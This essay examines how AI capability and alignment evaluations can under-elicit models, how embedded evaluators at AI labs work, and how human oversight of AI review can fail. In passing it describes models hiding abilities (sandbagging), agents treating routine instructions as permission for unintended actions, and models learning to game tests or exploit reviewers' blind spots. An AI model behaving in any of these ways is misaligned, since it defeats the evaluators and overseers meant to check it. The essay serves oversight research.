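Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. Testers build 20 practice networks and give the model five attempts at each, and it fails all 100 times. They conclude in their report that the model lacks the ability.

A judge model then applies a rubric, and every item passes. The report gives the number of attempts, the testers used the same settings throughout, and the logs match the report. The report also includes a confidence interval. With no successes in 100 attempts, the success rate is probably below 3 per cent.

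An experienced evaluator would say the testers had tried too little. The 3 per cent limit applies only to this prompt, these tools and this amount of time. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and most faults in it lower the score, much as most faults in the Glasgow apparatus lowered the reading. For example, the model might succeed 30 per cent of the time with a working command line but fail every attempt in the test because the command line there cuts off long messages. Another 100 attempts would then only make the wrong answer look more certain.

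The limit could mislead readers even if the equipment worked. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts with it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The published report would reveal little of this. The table lists records that would help a reviewer.

| Record | Sign that the testers tried too little |
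|---|---|
| A list of every set-up tried | All attempts used one prompt and one set of tools |
| Full transcripts | The model refused, ran out of time or fought with broken tools |
| Scores in the order the testers obtained them | The score was still rising when they stopped |
| Hours spent improving the set-up | Attackers could easily spend far more |
| A test on a model known to have the ability | The same procedure fails to find it there too |

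The last record serves the same purpose as the test pulses that Weber's critics added to their detectors. Testers could train a capable model to hide its ability and then see whether their procedure reveals it. If it doesn't, the new model's failures are only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A rubric should require all five records, but the judge would still have to decide when to stop asking for more. One reasonable rule is to stop when several different improvements in a row have failed to raise the score, but it takes experience to tell which improvements are really different. Rewording the prompt ten times, for example, may count for less than replacing the command line once.

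This kind of judgement has already affected published results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began measuring how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on software tasks. METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how its staff handled what they detected in the runs. OpenAI had provided the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding tool for outside testers. The guide recorded practical knowledge that evaluators would otherwise have to discover themselves. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

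### Does a young field have norms to break?

An evaluator who says "too little was tried" may be applying the field's standard or only a personal one. Under the working test, the standard is an unwritten norm only if other competent evaluators would also reject the same report and others like it.

AI safety researchers have inherited some norms that pass this test, such as not choosing a result by its test score. It is less clear that they share many norms of their own. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and sees no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are planning to audit safety claims before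 companies have learned to make them clear enough to audit.

Carlsmith also notes that alignment is a young field with few experts, who disagree about which existing work is good. Baig and colleagues' test of research taste suggests that researchers agree often enough for a judge to learn something, but not often enough to treat one researcher's verdict as the field's.

METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models is a more concrete example. METR staff worked inside the company and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate from the main benchmark ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the data. Few physicists would consider a measurement method settled if the choice of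 analysis could change the result that much.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but they think it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The evaluators had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a great deal of other unpublished data, so lack of access doesn't easily explain the disagreement.

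Some norms may be forming anyway. In the public version of the same report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

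A judge that checked the public sentence against the private figures would pass it, since 1.97 is less than 2. But many scientists would correct a colleague who described 1.97 that way when readers cared whether the number had reached 2. A rubric could now include a criterion for results close to a threshold, but the public had no sign that one was needed until METR compared the two versions.

An automated reviewer should treat disputed standards differently from settled ones. If experienced evaluators agree that a test was too weak, the reviewer can flag a violation. If they disagree, the reviewer should report the disagreement, because a single verdict would inadvertently decide a question the field has not settled.

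### Instructions that leave room for judgement

Developers face a similar problem when they tell models how to behave. OpenAI does this in a document called the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that the October 2026 version drops much of the detailed style advice and organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. But OpenAI expects more capable models to need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and it still sets some firm limits.

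Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, also gives reasons for its guidance. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement. Both companies have in effect accepted Wittgenstein's point that adding rules doesn't remove the need to understand them.

This probably helps a model in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes the model's conduct harder to check. A judge can search a log for a forbidden command fairly easily, but deciding whether an agent served a user's real intentions requires knowledge of what people in that job normally mean by such a request. The same month, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission for something no one intended.

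Few workplaces write down what "clean up the test server" excludes, so new employees learn it from colleagues' reactions. An agent and the model judging it might both miss such an exclusion if they learned from similar text. Developers could check for this by having staff mark transcripts in which an agent went too far, without saying which rule it broke, and measuring how often the judge agrees. They should include cases in which the agent was right to use its initiative, so that the test also measures false alarms.

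### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. Companies use their models internally long before they release them, and many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. A test of the finished model can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents or how staff respond to an alarm.

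METR had already gone somewhat further in 2025, when it relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

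Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had begun to receive this access. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, without publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave them equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

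In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The other two have published fuller terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

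| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
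| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether it mattered | How redactions and missing access affected the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, only access and free use of models.

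The OpenAI pilots fall short of the original promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for running the pilots voluntarily.

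### What evaluators can learn and what they can pass on

The Glasgow physicists learned a great deal from two visits of a week each, so an evaluator could learn a lot in six weeks. METR's staff already run evaluations, so they are more like the Glasgow group visiting Moscow than a sociologist learning physics from scratch. They can see which test results make the company's researchers suspicious and which internal figures nobody trusts.

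Still, evaluators have little time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. Collins needed years among gravitational-wave physicists to learn whose opinions they took seriously, though an evaluator has a narrower job. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

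Evaluators may find it harder to pass on what they learn than to learn it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Unwritten norms come up mostly in conversation. If a researcher mentioned over lunch that nobody trusts a certain safety test, Apollo couldn't publish the remark without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence.

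The rule is partly sensible, because lunchtime remarks are often wrong and the rule gives evaluators a reason to look for evidence in the records. Apollo could use the remark to decide which test to examine. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But outside reviewers and judge models probably couldn't learn a norm that leaves no record.

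Redactions cause a similar loss. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, though not the missing evidence itself.

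Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The contrast between the two studies suggests that as evaluators see more, they may be able to publish less of what convinces them. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, much as the American regulator trusts the manufacturers' engineers. The contrast doesn't show that companies have become more secretive, because the two studies asked different questions.

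### When insiders stop noticing

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this trust would be misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

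These objections are serious for METR as an auditor, but less so for METR as a way of learning unwritten practice. Learning it usually requires the closeness that auditors should avoid, because people tell a friend things about their work that they would not tell an inspector. One solution is to have one team work closely enough with the laboratory to learn how it operates, and a more distant team decide whether the laboratory's work is good enough.

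Even an honest insider can absorb a laboratory's lapses along with its norms. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Shuttle engineers first treated O-ring damage as a problem, but as the shuttle kept returning safely over several years, they came to regard some damage as an acceptable risk. The safe returns were weak evidence for that view. If every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had a 38 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights.

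A new evaluator at an AI laboratory might object in the first week that staff routinely dismiss a certain alarm. By the third month, after seeing many of these alarms turn out to be false, the evaluator might dismiss them too. Insiders would find this lapse hard to notice because nobody would have to be corrupt and some of the dismissals would be good practice.

OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address financial and career incentives more than habits. Evaluators could write down everything that surprises them in the first few days and have an outsider reread the list at the end. They could also compare laboratories. If one investigates an alarm that another ignores, at least one of them should be able to explain why.

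If developers train a judge model on the laboratory's past decisions, it will learn from every alarm that staff wrongly dismissed, even though it has no friendships with them. A judge that works only from written rules would keep raising those alarms, and staff might then switch off the rule because it raised too many.

### Adding a person to the loop

Companies often respond to worries about automated review by promising that a person will check the results. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* argues that in research ethics, adding a human check can make matters worse. It considers a committee that uses a language model to sort proposed studies by how much scrutiny they need. The model can't observe ethical principles directly, so it relies on proxies. For example, it might check that a consent form contains the required statements, when the committee cares whether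 patients will understand what they are agreeing to.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the model misses, but they may rely on it too much, and a model that learns from their feedback may learn to produce judgments they like or to exploit what they overlook. Suppose 50 of the proposed studies are risky, and reviewers working alone would catch 40. The model marks 40 of the 50 as risky, and the reviewers confirm 36 of those. They only glance at the ten it marked as safe and catch three. Together they catch 39, one fewer than the reviewers would alone, and the 11 risky studies they approved by mistake become training examples of acceptable research.

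That calculation uses invented numbers, and the paper argues that the danger exists but doesn't measure it. With a better model or more careful reviewers, model and reviewer together would do better than either alone. Still, the mechanism would apply to AI safety work, where an overworked researcher might approve an agent's evaluation because it looks like others that colleagues approved.

Passi and Singh reach a related conclusion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They watched the lab's scientists discover that seemingly complete results had come from shortcuts, misaligned data or a flawed reference. Passi and Singh distinguish a method, which a scientific community has agreed on and can defend, from the steps an agent improvises to reach a result. A correct result doesn't show that the agent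 used an acceptable method.

They conclude that a person can oversee an agent only with enough knowledge of it, a clear view of what it does, real control over it and time to step in. They add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes. The research-ethics paper recommends calibration drills, among other remedies. A safety team could run one by occasionally slipping in an evaluation that experienced colleagues had deliberately weakened, for example by giving the model a broken command line. The team would then count how often the reviewer and the judge model each notice the problem.
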